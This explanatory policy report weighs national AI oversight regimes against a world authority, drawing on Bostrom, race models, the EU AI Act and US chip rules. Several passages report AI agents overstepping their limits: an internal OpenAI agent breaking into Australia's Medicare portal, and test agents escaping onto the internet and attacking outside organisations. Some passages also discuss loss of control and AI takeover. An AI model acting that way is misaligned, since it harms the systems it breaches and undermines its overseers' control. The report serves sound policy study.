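# Overseeing advanced AI: a single world authority or independent national regimes

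## What is being asked, and the range of possible answers

Oversight of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) means setting rules for AI systems, checking that people follow them, enforcing them and responding when something goes wrong. It mainly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies in a handful of states build these systems. In 2026 most of the oversight that existed came from national regimes, meaning the laws, regulators and testing bodies of a single state or of the European Union. People disagree about whether separate regimes can do this work by coordinating or whether it requires one authority above all states. This disagreement overlaps with an older dispute in political philosophy about world government, but many arguments in one do not apply to the other.

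### A breach across borders

Suppose a company in the United States trains a model and runs it on servers in a second country. An AI agent (a program that pursues a goal by acting on computers, without a person approving each action) is built on the model and breaks into a bank in Barbados. Who had the right to test the model beforehand, who could have stopped the agent, and who may punish the company? Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, faced a version of this question at a United Nations (UN) summit in Bridgetown in November 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), she agreed that the laboratory should have to pay, and that Barbados should be able to shut off the laboratory's models with a "kill switch" in an emergency. She would make the switch a condition of sale, which would give a state some control over the products it buys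 but would not cover an agent that nobody in Barbados has bought.

Australia had already faced this difficulty. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, an agent that OpenAI was running internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. It sent the notice to an email address for tips from the public, where staff first noticed it the next afternoon. OpenAI said it had found no evidence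 of access to patient records.

Nobody in Australia had a right to test that agent. The country's AI Safety Institute began as an advisory body without statutory powers (IDM, *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*). British and American institutes test frontier models, but under voluntary agreements with the companies. No multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work (Accascina 2026, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*).

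Australia also could not have stopped an agent it did not know about. India had the same problem. Its cybersecurity agency disclosed in October that AI agents under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations without anyone there noticing, according to Nepali Times' *Is your money safe when banks go AI?*. The state where the developer is based has far more power. In June an American directive required Anthropic, another developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models. The company could not verify nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all users for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

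An Australian taskforce set out to determine whether OpenAI had broken the law. Government sources thought this unlikely, according to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the broadcaster ABC. American law is not much clearer. In Khaleej Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026), law professor Ryan Calo argues that a criminal case against the maker would require at least recklessness. Other experts in the article think a civil claim would have a better chance, though there is no precedent for one. Australia has since promised criminal penalties, compulsory incident reports and a regulator able to evaluate models. HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI will probably face no consequences for the breach, which the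 prime minister described as minor.

A criminal campaign in Latin America crossed more borders. A hacking group called CyberCartel allegedly used American models, and one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, against more than 400 financial institutions. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* cautions that the figure counts targets and that nobody has verified the claims for all of them. Straiker, the security start-up that found the campaign, alerted the models' makers. Anthropic blocked the group, but Straiker was still trying to reach Moonshot when Tom's Hardware published *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks*. The cross-border response therefore depended at least partly on whether Straiker could get an answer from Moonshot.

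### The four tasks of oversight

Of Mottley's two demands, making a laboratory pay is enforcement and a kill switch is a means of response. A government could have either without the other.

Setting rules means deciding what the makers and users of AI must and must not do, and which systems the rules cover. For example, Australian law already requires firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and this duty may become the pattern for AI companies, according to TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Checking means finding out from evidence whether people keep the rules, for example by testing a model or inspecting a data centre. It is usually called verification when the parties do not trust one another.

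Enforcing means making a rule-breaker comply or punishing them, through fines, prosecution, exclusion from a market or an order to shut down. Responding means dealing with an incident during and after it, by warning the people at risk, cutting off the system and tracing the cause. Unlike enforcement, a response does not require that anyone broke a rule, which is why Australia could need an urgent response to an act that perhaps broke no Australian law.

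The tasks can be handled at different levels. Biometric Update describes a division of labour already taking shape, in which the UN provides a place to coordinate, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments make and enforce obligations, and independent evaluators verify compliance. The framework that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed at Bridgetown covers shared safety measures, testing, transparency and independent evaluation, with support for countries that need help applying them. allAfrica's list of the framework's contents does not include penalties.

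Incident response suffers partly from a lack of trained people. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* cites UN figures showing that high-income countries have about 500 incident-response teams and low-income countries have six. A world authority with the power to punish would not by itself close that gap, and closing it would not restrain a reckless laboratory. The case for central power therefore has to be judged separately for each task.

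### From national rules to a world state

Sovereignty is a state's right to make final decisions within its own territory, free of rules it has not accepted. The table ranks the main arrangements by how much of that right states transfer to a central authority, from least to most.

| Arrangement | How it works | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Independent national regimes | Each state makes and enforces its own rules | Nothing in law, though it stays exposed to what other states allow |
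| Coordinated regimes | States align their tests, terms and incident reports, and each keeps its own law | Some freedom to differ, which it can take back at will |
| Treaty with an inspection agency | States accept common limits and admit international inspectors | Some secrecy, and the freedom to exceed the limits while it remains a party |
| Agency that licenses or owns | Nobody may build frontier AI without the agency's permission, or the agency alone builds it | The final decision on frontier AI in its territory |
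| Federal world government | A world legislature, executive and courts hold general powers, and states keep the rest | The final decision on everything the constitution assigns to the centre, perhaps including armies and some taxes |

The United States delegation warned against centralised control of AI at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to The Star's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit* (2026). The United States had also opposed a UN scientific panel of 40 experts whose job is to publish annual reports. The General Assembly approved the panel by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against it. The American representative objected that the governance of AI is not a matter for the UN to dictate, according to InfoCom's *Ο ΟΗΕ διορίζει σαράντα διεθνείς επιστήμονες για την AI* (2026).

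Guterres has mostly argued for coordinated regimes. In a July speech published by the United Nations, he said that when countries align how they test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, "safety travels with the technology". WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that at Bridgetown he spoke of strengthening national approaches without assuming that one model fits all. The summit did not aim at a treaty or binding rules. According to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, he also wants independent, credible oversight behind the framework. That could mean international inspectors or, just as easily, national evaluators who share their results.

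A single authority here means an international body whose decisions on AI bind every state, including those that object. Accascina takes the International Atomic Energy Agency as his model because its staff work inside the facilities that handle nuclear material. But an inspection treaty binds only the states that sign it. A licensing agency would be a single authority only if its founders found a way to bind the states that stayed out.

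In late 2026, no institution had binding worldwide authority over AI. The UN's scientific panel could only report, and the Bridgetown framework was still a call for states to begin talks.

Even a modest role for the UN was hard to agree on. In November the United States and the European Union objected to a draft resolution on AI governance, which a UN committee then passed with 79 votes in favour, 57 against and 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, had said at a summit in July that agreement among the 193 member states is "almost impossible" to find (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026).

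The right-hand column of the table describes legal rights, whose practical value differs greatly between states. The United States has laboratories on its soil and can order one to withdraw a model. Barbados has the same formal right to decide on its own territory but very little AI development to apply it to. When Washington suspended Anthropic's models and later let roughly a hundred American institutions use the most capable one, people elsewhere lost access without any say. Accascina concludes that the power to decide who gets such technology now rests by default with one national administration. A state like Barbados would give up almost nothing by admitting inspectors under a treaty, and might gain information it has never had. The United States and China would lose real control under the same treaty, but without those two it would miss much of what it was meant to cover.

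### The singleton

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, introduced the concept of a singleton, which spans the categories in the table. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The definition does not require offices, elections or written law. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine powerful enough that nobody could thwart its plans.

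Bostrom's least familiar example of a singleton is a moral code, with no ruler, that tells its followers to give preferential treatment to other followers. As more people adopt the code, staying outside becomes a greater disadvantage, and if the followers can monitor and enforce compliance well enough, everyone else will join out of self-interest. Bostrom counts the result as a singleton if the code is detailed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society towards goals. The EA Forum's entry on the term loosely describes the requirement as humanity behaving roughly like a coherent agent.

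World government is only one type of singleton, and a strict reading of the definition excludes some world governments. Bostrom notes that a government of the Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. By the same reasoning, a federation too weak to hold a rebellious member would not qualify either, because it would not be supreme. Such a federation might also lack the powers that make people fear a singleton.

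All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The danger is that if a singleton is bad, no other state remains to overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

Coordination on AI does not logically require a government, since self-enforcing norms or agreements might supply some of it. Rejecting a world government would not rule out a singleton, because an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to keep everyone else from catching up. Bostrom thinks life originating on Earth will more likely than not eventually form a singleton of some kind, but he offers this as an opinion based largely on a historical trend towards larger units of organisation.

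### One technology or general government

A world authority over AI could decide who may train a powerful model and on what conditions. It would not control schools, criminal law or borders, and it would not be a singleton on Bostrom's definition, since it would control neither taxation nor territory. Some objections to world government therefore do not apply to it. For example, a dissident cannot flee a world state, but could still move between countries if the only world body were an AI regulator. Other objections apply to both, such as the risk that a single body's bad rule would bind everyone.

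The distinction is hard to maintain for two reasons. First, an agency that owned all frontier AI would hold whatever power that AI confers, and if that power were decisive, a charter limiting the agency to one technology might not restrain it. Second, to compel a nuclear-armed state with its own laboratories, the agency would need either the backing of other great powers or armed forces of its own, and if it had those, it would be hard to describe as a technical regulator.

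That leaves three questions to ask about each kind of authority. Does overseeing advanced AI require central power, and if so, for which of the four tasks? Would such a power become tyrannical? Could it be democratic when the billions of people under it have never thought of themselves as one electorate? Answering one question does not settle the others, since a world majority could vote freely and still oppress a minority, and a technical agency could be harmless without answering to voters. If states can oversee AI adequately by coordinating, even a modest risk of tyranny is a strong reason not to build a central power. If they cannot, that risk has to be weighed against the danger from AI that nobody effectively controls.

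## Why one lax country could undo the rules of all the others

The case for a single world authority begins with how many countries must adopt a rule before it protects anyone. A national speed limit makes a country's roads safer whatever its neighbours do, but a national rule against releasing a dangerous AI model may achieve very little if a laboratory abroad releases a similar one, because people can copy software across any border. Everyone's safety then depends largely on the country with the weakest oversight.

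### Total effort, best effort and the weakest link

Economists treat safety from a shared danger as a public good. One person can benefit from it without leaving less for others, and nobody can exclude those who did not help provide it. Everyone therefore has a reason to free-ride, or leave the work to others.

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of the group members' contributions. In *From weakest-link to best-shot*, Jack Hirshleifer (1983) described two other rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the amount equals the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it equals the largest, as when any one person's effort might win a prize that benefits everyone.

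Scott Barrett, an economist who studies international agreements, applied these rules to states in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Cuts in greenhouse gases add up, so total effort counts. The polio vaccines were a best-shot good, since American researchers developed them and the whole world used them. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because the effort fails if even one country does not eliminate the disease. Barrett also treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good. A pathogen released anywhere would threaten every country, yet each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of prevention and cannot rely on the others. He therefore expects states to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, such as by stockpiling vaccines.

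Deliberate misuse is the AI risk most like the bioterrorism case. A criminal who wants help with a weapon or a hack needs only one capable model without effective safeguards, and can look for it wherever oversight is weakest. The comparison fits open-weight models best, because anyone can download their trained parameters and strip out the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Victims' own defences still help, since a bank that has fixed the flaws in its software is safer whatever a foreign regulator does.

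Loss of control means that an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they can no longer stop it. If one such system could do worldwide damage, this too is a weakest-link problem, but only among the places able to build or run such a system. Accidents vary more. A faulty diagnostic tool, for example, harms patients in the hospitals that use it, so the damage adds up country by country and each country benefits from its own precautions. AI safety research is mostly a best-shot good, provided the discoverers share it, though a careless developer may still not use the results.

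Weakest-link problems are not necessarily hard to solve. Hirshleifer found that groups under-provide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than when contributions simply add up, and most severely under the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts. Under the weakest-link rule, anyone who shirks also loses the benefit of the others' work. Harrison and Hirshleifer's experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed this ranking.

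The eradication of smallpox only partly supports this. Eradication cost about $100 million more than controlling the disease and had estimated benefits of about $1.35 billion a year, yet it nearly failed. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) explains that some countries could not eliminate the disease on their own, so success depended on help from others, and the money was hard to raise.

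A further difficulty with AI is that the last country without rules may gain by staying that way, since developers seeking light regulation would have nowhere else to go. That would make the final step a prisoners' dilemma, in which each party does better by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. Smallpox did not pose this problem, because the last country to eliminate it gained by being able to stop vaccinating.

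### An illustrative calculation

Suppose five states can each build AI capable of causing a global catastrophe, and each has a 1% chance a year of an oversight failure that leads to one. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five states get through a year safely is 0.99 to the fifth power, or 95.1%, which leaves a 4.9% risk of catastrophe. Over ten years, the chance of safety falls to 0.99 to the fiftieth power, or about 60%, and the risk rises to about 40%, although no single government's risk looks alarming on its own.

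| Illustrative arrangement | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Five states at 1% each | 4.9% | 39.5% |
| Four states at 0.1%, one at 1% | 1.4% | 13.1% |
| Five states at 0.1% each | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| One authority at 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |

In the second row, four states have made their oversight ten times safer and the fifth has done nothing. The four have cut the total risk over the decade from 40% to 13%, but that is more than twice what it would be if the fifth state had matched them. The fifth now accounts for roughly 70% of the remaining risk. Under a strict weakest-link rule, the four states' extra care would not have reduced the risk at all, so "undo" is too strong a word for this case. The word would be accurate if the most reckless developers moved to the fifth state and raised its risk as the others tightened their rules.

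The apparent case for a single authority in the last row is based on the assumption that one office supervising the laboratories of five states fails no more often than one state's regulator supervising its own. Merging the regulators does not remove any laboratories, so if each state's laboratories still had a separate 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the yearly risk would stay at 4.9%. An authority lowers that risk only by making weak oversight stricter or by reducing the number of dangerous projects.

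The authority's errors would also apply everywhere. Suppose that a safety test misses a dangerous flaw 20% of the time. If five national bodies use independent tests, all five miss the flaw in only 0.03% of cases. An authority with one test misses it in 20% of cases, and no other regulator would check the model again. Five national bodies provide this extra protection only if a discovery by one of them can stop the model everywhere, which separate regimes cannot guarantee. An authority could also run several different tests itself.

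National regimes' failures are probably not independent, because bodies that copy one another's methods will miss the same problems. If the five regimes in the example always failed in the same years, their combined risk would be 1% a year instead of 4.9%.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), gives a more general argument for worldwide coverage. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because a bomb needs several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough.

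His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough out of the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. The default condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. The world has no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially when vital security interests are involved. And people's motives vary widely: many act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

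| Vulnerability | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals or small groups | Nuclear bombs that a student could build |
| Type-2a | Powerful actors have a strong incentive to use a devastating capability | A nuclear standoff in which whoever strikes first survives |
| Type-2b | Very many people gain from slightly harmful acts, and the harm accumulates | A far more severe form of global warming |
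| Type-0 | A technology has a hidden danger that even well-coordinated actors would miss | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Misuse of AI by a small group would be Type-1 if it did enough damage. Bostrom classes a race to build superintelligent machines as Type-2a, since a leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

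He considers four possible responses. Ending technological development is hardly realistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Changing people's motives would help little against Type-1 dangers, because even one destructive person may be enough to cause disaster. He guesses that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5% or 10%. That leaves preventive policing, with surveillance good enough to intercept almost anyone preparing a destructive act, and global governance that can hold states to an agreement even when they have strong reasons to break it.

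Some dangers require both, and Bostrom comes closest to the weakest-link argument when he discusses them. He argues that if one malicious use of biotechnology could kill billions, it would be unacceptable for "even a single state" to lack the means to prevent it. Even an otherwise well-governed country that refused to adopt those means because its constitution protects privacy would resemble a failed state that shelters pirates.

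Bostrom also doubts that the world can wait to act until the danger is clear. The superpowers knew throughout the Cold War that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A dangerous discovery might leave only days to negotiate an agreement that may take decades to reach.

He nevertheless regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He claims to have found one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and leaves open whether it is outweighed by other considerations, such as that a world government would be a "single point of failure". His argument requires only a power that can settle disputes that could otherwise end in devastation. A dominant superpower could supply it as well as an international institution could.

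The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world increasingly vulnerable in this way, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too heavily on governance. His doubt directly weakens Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom accepts that its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

Bostrom's measure of devastation counts only deaths and lost output, so a permanent world dictatorship that kept people alive and factories running would not count as devastation. A government that prevented every black ball could therefore still be a disaster by another standard.

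### How a race lowers everyone's safety

A lax country could weaken oversight elsewhere by making careful countries hurry, even if it never causes a disaster itself. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise.

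Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning in proportion to 1/*μ*, and each win taken from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut only raises its own risk. The gain and loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), and teams choose full safety if that figure exceeds 1. With *μ* and *e* both at 1, two teams choose a safety of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, while five choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. Halving the enmity cuts the risk to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

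If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, and one that is only 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. A careful leader therefore lowers its own safety standards when a rival catches up.

In the model, the risk is lowest when nobody knows anyone's capability, so verification could increase the risk if inspections reveal who is ahead. But as Armstrong and colleagues point out, secrecy can interfere with the trust that an agreement needs.

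More teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team seldom beats many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, the model gives a risk of 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

The percentages come from a model with no regulators and a single finish line, where the winner's success or failure determines the outcome for everyone, so they are not forecasts. If several companies can reach the same capability a few weeks apart and all stay in business, being first is worth less and the pressure to skimp on safety is weaker. Still, the incentive to skimp does not depend on the exact numbers. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, expect that developers in a race will spend less on safety research and be less willing to accept delays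 for testing.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. Two willing governments could do any of these without a higher authority.

### How many countries matter

If the danger lies in training frontier models, the few governments whose companies can train them could cover most of it, and an agreement among them would be a far smaller undertaking than a world authority. In a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly (2009) makes a similar point about climate change, noting that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to have a significant effect.

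However, open-weight models have tended to follow the leading closed models within months, and anyone with suitable hardware can then run them. Training also becomes cheaper as methods improve. If, for example, the cost of reaching a given level of ability halved every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $31 million in five years and about $1 million in ten. The frontier would have advanced by then, so the number of countries at the frontier could stay small even as more countries became able to reproduce today's leading models.

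Which number matters depends on the danger. In a race for dominance, the leaders matter most. For misuse, a model matters if it is good enough to help with a particular crime, and it remains just as useful to a criminal after a better one appears. It becomes less dangerous only if defences improve. Bostrom expects some destructive technologies to be difficult to use at first, so that for perhaps several years only a few specialists could use them and others would have time to prepare countermeasures. If open-weight models follow the leading ones within months, there could be much less time to prepare for AI.

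Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so customers would not own the machines. Closed AI models already work in roughly this way, since the company runs the model and can block a user. A company that publishes the weights gives up that control. A rule on publication has to cover only the countries where capable developers are based, but it must be in force before the release. After that, a rule on use would have to cover every country where someone might run a copy.

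When many actors can each take a step alone, one of them will probably take it, even if most of them think it unwise. Bostrom calls this the unilateralist's curse. If each of 20 developers had an independent 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did so would be 64%.

### Worldwide coverage without a world authority

Even if the rules have to reach every country, one body need not make and enforce them. Smallpox had to be eliminated everywhere, and national programmes, international coordination and outside money achieved that. The World Health Organization led the campaign but had no authority to end the civil war in Sudan, where a break in the fighting may have been essential to success.

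The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, reached nearly worldwide membership by restricting trade with countries that stayed out. It also paid developing countries for the extra cost of complying. Anomaly adds that the chemicals it banned had fairly cheap substitutes, unlike fossil fuels. A government that sees advanced AI as a source of wealth and military power may think the technology has no substitute either, which would make payments and trade restrictions less persuasive.

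*Transnational Public Goods* (2001) offers some theoretical support for coordination. It shows that self-enforcing arrangements can achieve more than states would separately for "weaker-link" goods, where the smallest contribution counts most but the others still add something. The five-state example fits this pattern because the four careful states greatly reduced the risk without the fifth's help. Repeated dealings between rivals can also sustain cooperation.

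Rules that legally cover every country can still achieve little. The International Health Regulations applied to China when the respiratory disease SARS broke out there, but they required reports of only plague, cholera and yellow fever. The Chinese authorities kept the outbreak secret, and it spread around the world within weeks. Barrett, in his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, traces such weaknesses to sovereignty, but he sees no reason to presume that giving it up would leave the world better off. Peoples want different things, and a world government would inevitably favour some over others.

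The argument for a single authority therefore also depends on the premise that some state able to build or release dangerous AI would refuse to join an agreement, and that the others could neither pay it enough nor pressure it enough to change its mind. An authority would face the same state and would need some means of compelling it that the others lacked.

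## How national rules reach companies and countries abroad

A government has no right to inspect a laboratory in another country, but it can decide who sells in its market, what its companies export and which foreign goods its importers may buy. By late 2026 the European Union and the United States were both using such powers on foreign AI companies. These powers depend on a sale, a shipment or someone's consent, so they were of little help to Australia when an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal.

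### Selling into the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. The Act covers a California company with no European staff once it offers a model to customers in France. It does not cover systems built only for military or national security purposes.

The Act's heaviest duties fall on providers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes in any general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 calculations to train. Providers must assess and reduce the risks of developing such a model, document their safety tests and report serious incidents, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate a model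 before release, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The larger figure applies, so the cap is €15 million only for companies with turnover below €500 million.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) dates the first test of these powers to October. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that agents reached the open internet during tests and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Commission's AI Office judged the companies' voluntary explanations inadequate and formally asked about their safeguards, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 被欧盟调查，若认定违反 AI 法案最高罚全球 3% 营业额*. The replies arrived on 24 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic,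 OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information, and the Commission had not fined anyone four months after gaining its powers.

The Commission may also lack the power to act on these particular incidents. Some lawyers think the Act covers only models already on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the rules would not apply during testing but would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission gains authority only after the harm has begun. The people Bloomberg spoke to suggest a broader argument, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both companies sell other models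 in the EU, so the Commission can at least question them. It would have much less power over a laboratory that used all its models only internally.

### The Brussels effect

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (a 2012 article and a 2020 book) that EU rules often spread worldwide without a treaty. Companies adopt the EU standard everywhere because that costs less than making two versions of a product. Foreign governments may then copy the rules, partly because their own exporters already follow them.

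Bradford sets five conditions for a market's rules to spread abroad. The market must be large, and its regulators must have the expertise to enforce rules and the political will to make them strict. The rules must also target something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, and companies must find it impractical to treat markets differently. This last condition, which she calls non-divisibility, matters most for AI. A developer usually trains one large model for all its customers, so a safety test done for EU regulators also covers the model used in Brazil. But the developer can easily switch off a feature in one region or release it there later.

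National and regional AI rules have a mixed record of influencing companies and countries abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American, signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which commits them to risk assessment and incident reporting. South Korea passed an AI law in 2024 that, like the EU's, puts extra duties on high-impact uses and very large models, although its maximum fine is only about $20,000. But Meta refused to sign the EU code in 2025, and it had already excluded people and companies based in the EU from the licence for some of its Llama models.

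Signatures are also weak evidence that conduct has changed, since both signatories later had to answer questions about escaped agents. The effect is probably strongest for rules that cost little compared with the value of the European market, such as publishing a safety framework. A rule that forced a company to delay its best model by a year would give it a much stronger reason to withhold the model from Europe.

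### American control of chips

The United States can reach companies that sell nothing to Americans, because they need its chips. The foreign direct product rule applies American export law to some chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the law still applies after a foreign manufacturer builds those chips into a server. Quartz (2026) reports that the Commerce Department reminded exporters in May that they need a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries in other countries.

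Until 16 November 2026, a data centre in Singapore could still lawfully rent computing power from the same chips to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. On that day, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule intended to close this gap.

A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies from certain countries. The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, including China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The Vanguard USA's *BIS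 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Running at 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 750 H100s would need roughly 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A Chinese company could therefore still rent enough computing power for everyday work, but training a frontier model would be very slow.

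The rule binds the exporter first, then everyone further along the supply chain. If a data centre's operator refuses to name its customers, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a prohibited use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule extends beyond the direct customer, so it can cover a Singaporean firm that trains a model for a Chinese one. The rule also covers chips already installed, and data centres that were serving such customers before it was introduced have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

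Suppliers need a further licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where American officials see a high risk of diversion to China. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the parties file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists similar restrictions on the United Arab Emirates and notes that Israeli chip designers face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

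The US curbs still have gaps. Chinese companies can lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*, although its analysts doubt that American cloud companies would take the risk. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a company might rent smaller amounts from several unconnected sites. That would make it harder to train one large model, which needs its chips to work together, but would be much less of a problem for running many copies of a finished model.

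Enforcement also depends on foreign police and regulators. Singapore has been investigating firms suspected of false declarations about servers, and its home affairs ministry says American agencies did little to help despite repeated requests. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) reports that a government spokesperson wrote in a 16 November press statement that Singapore does not condone companies using their links with it to get round other countries' laws.

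China can retaliate, too. Its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures within days, and the obvious one would be to restrict critical mineral exports again, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. American policy has moved in both directions. In January the US Commerce Department had relaxed its policy on selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, by agreeing to consider applications case by case (BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026)).

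The rule has a more basic weakness as a form of AI oversight, because it depends on where a customer's parent company is based and sets no standard for what the customer builds. A Chinese developer could not rent chips in quantity even if it was careful, while a careless American one could fill a Malaysian data centre with them under the exemption. The same licences could carry safety conditions, and chips are easy enough to count that inspections could be based on them, but in 2026 Washington was using the licences mainly to stay ahead of China.

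### Withdrawing a model from foreigners

The June directive that made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 was the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Under American export law, letting a foreign national use controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States, so the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

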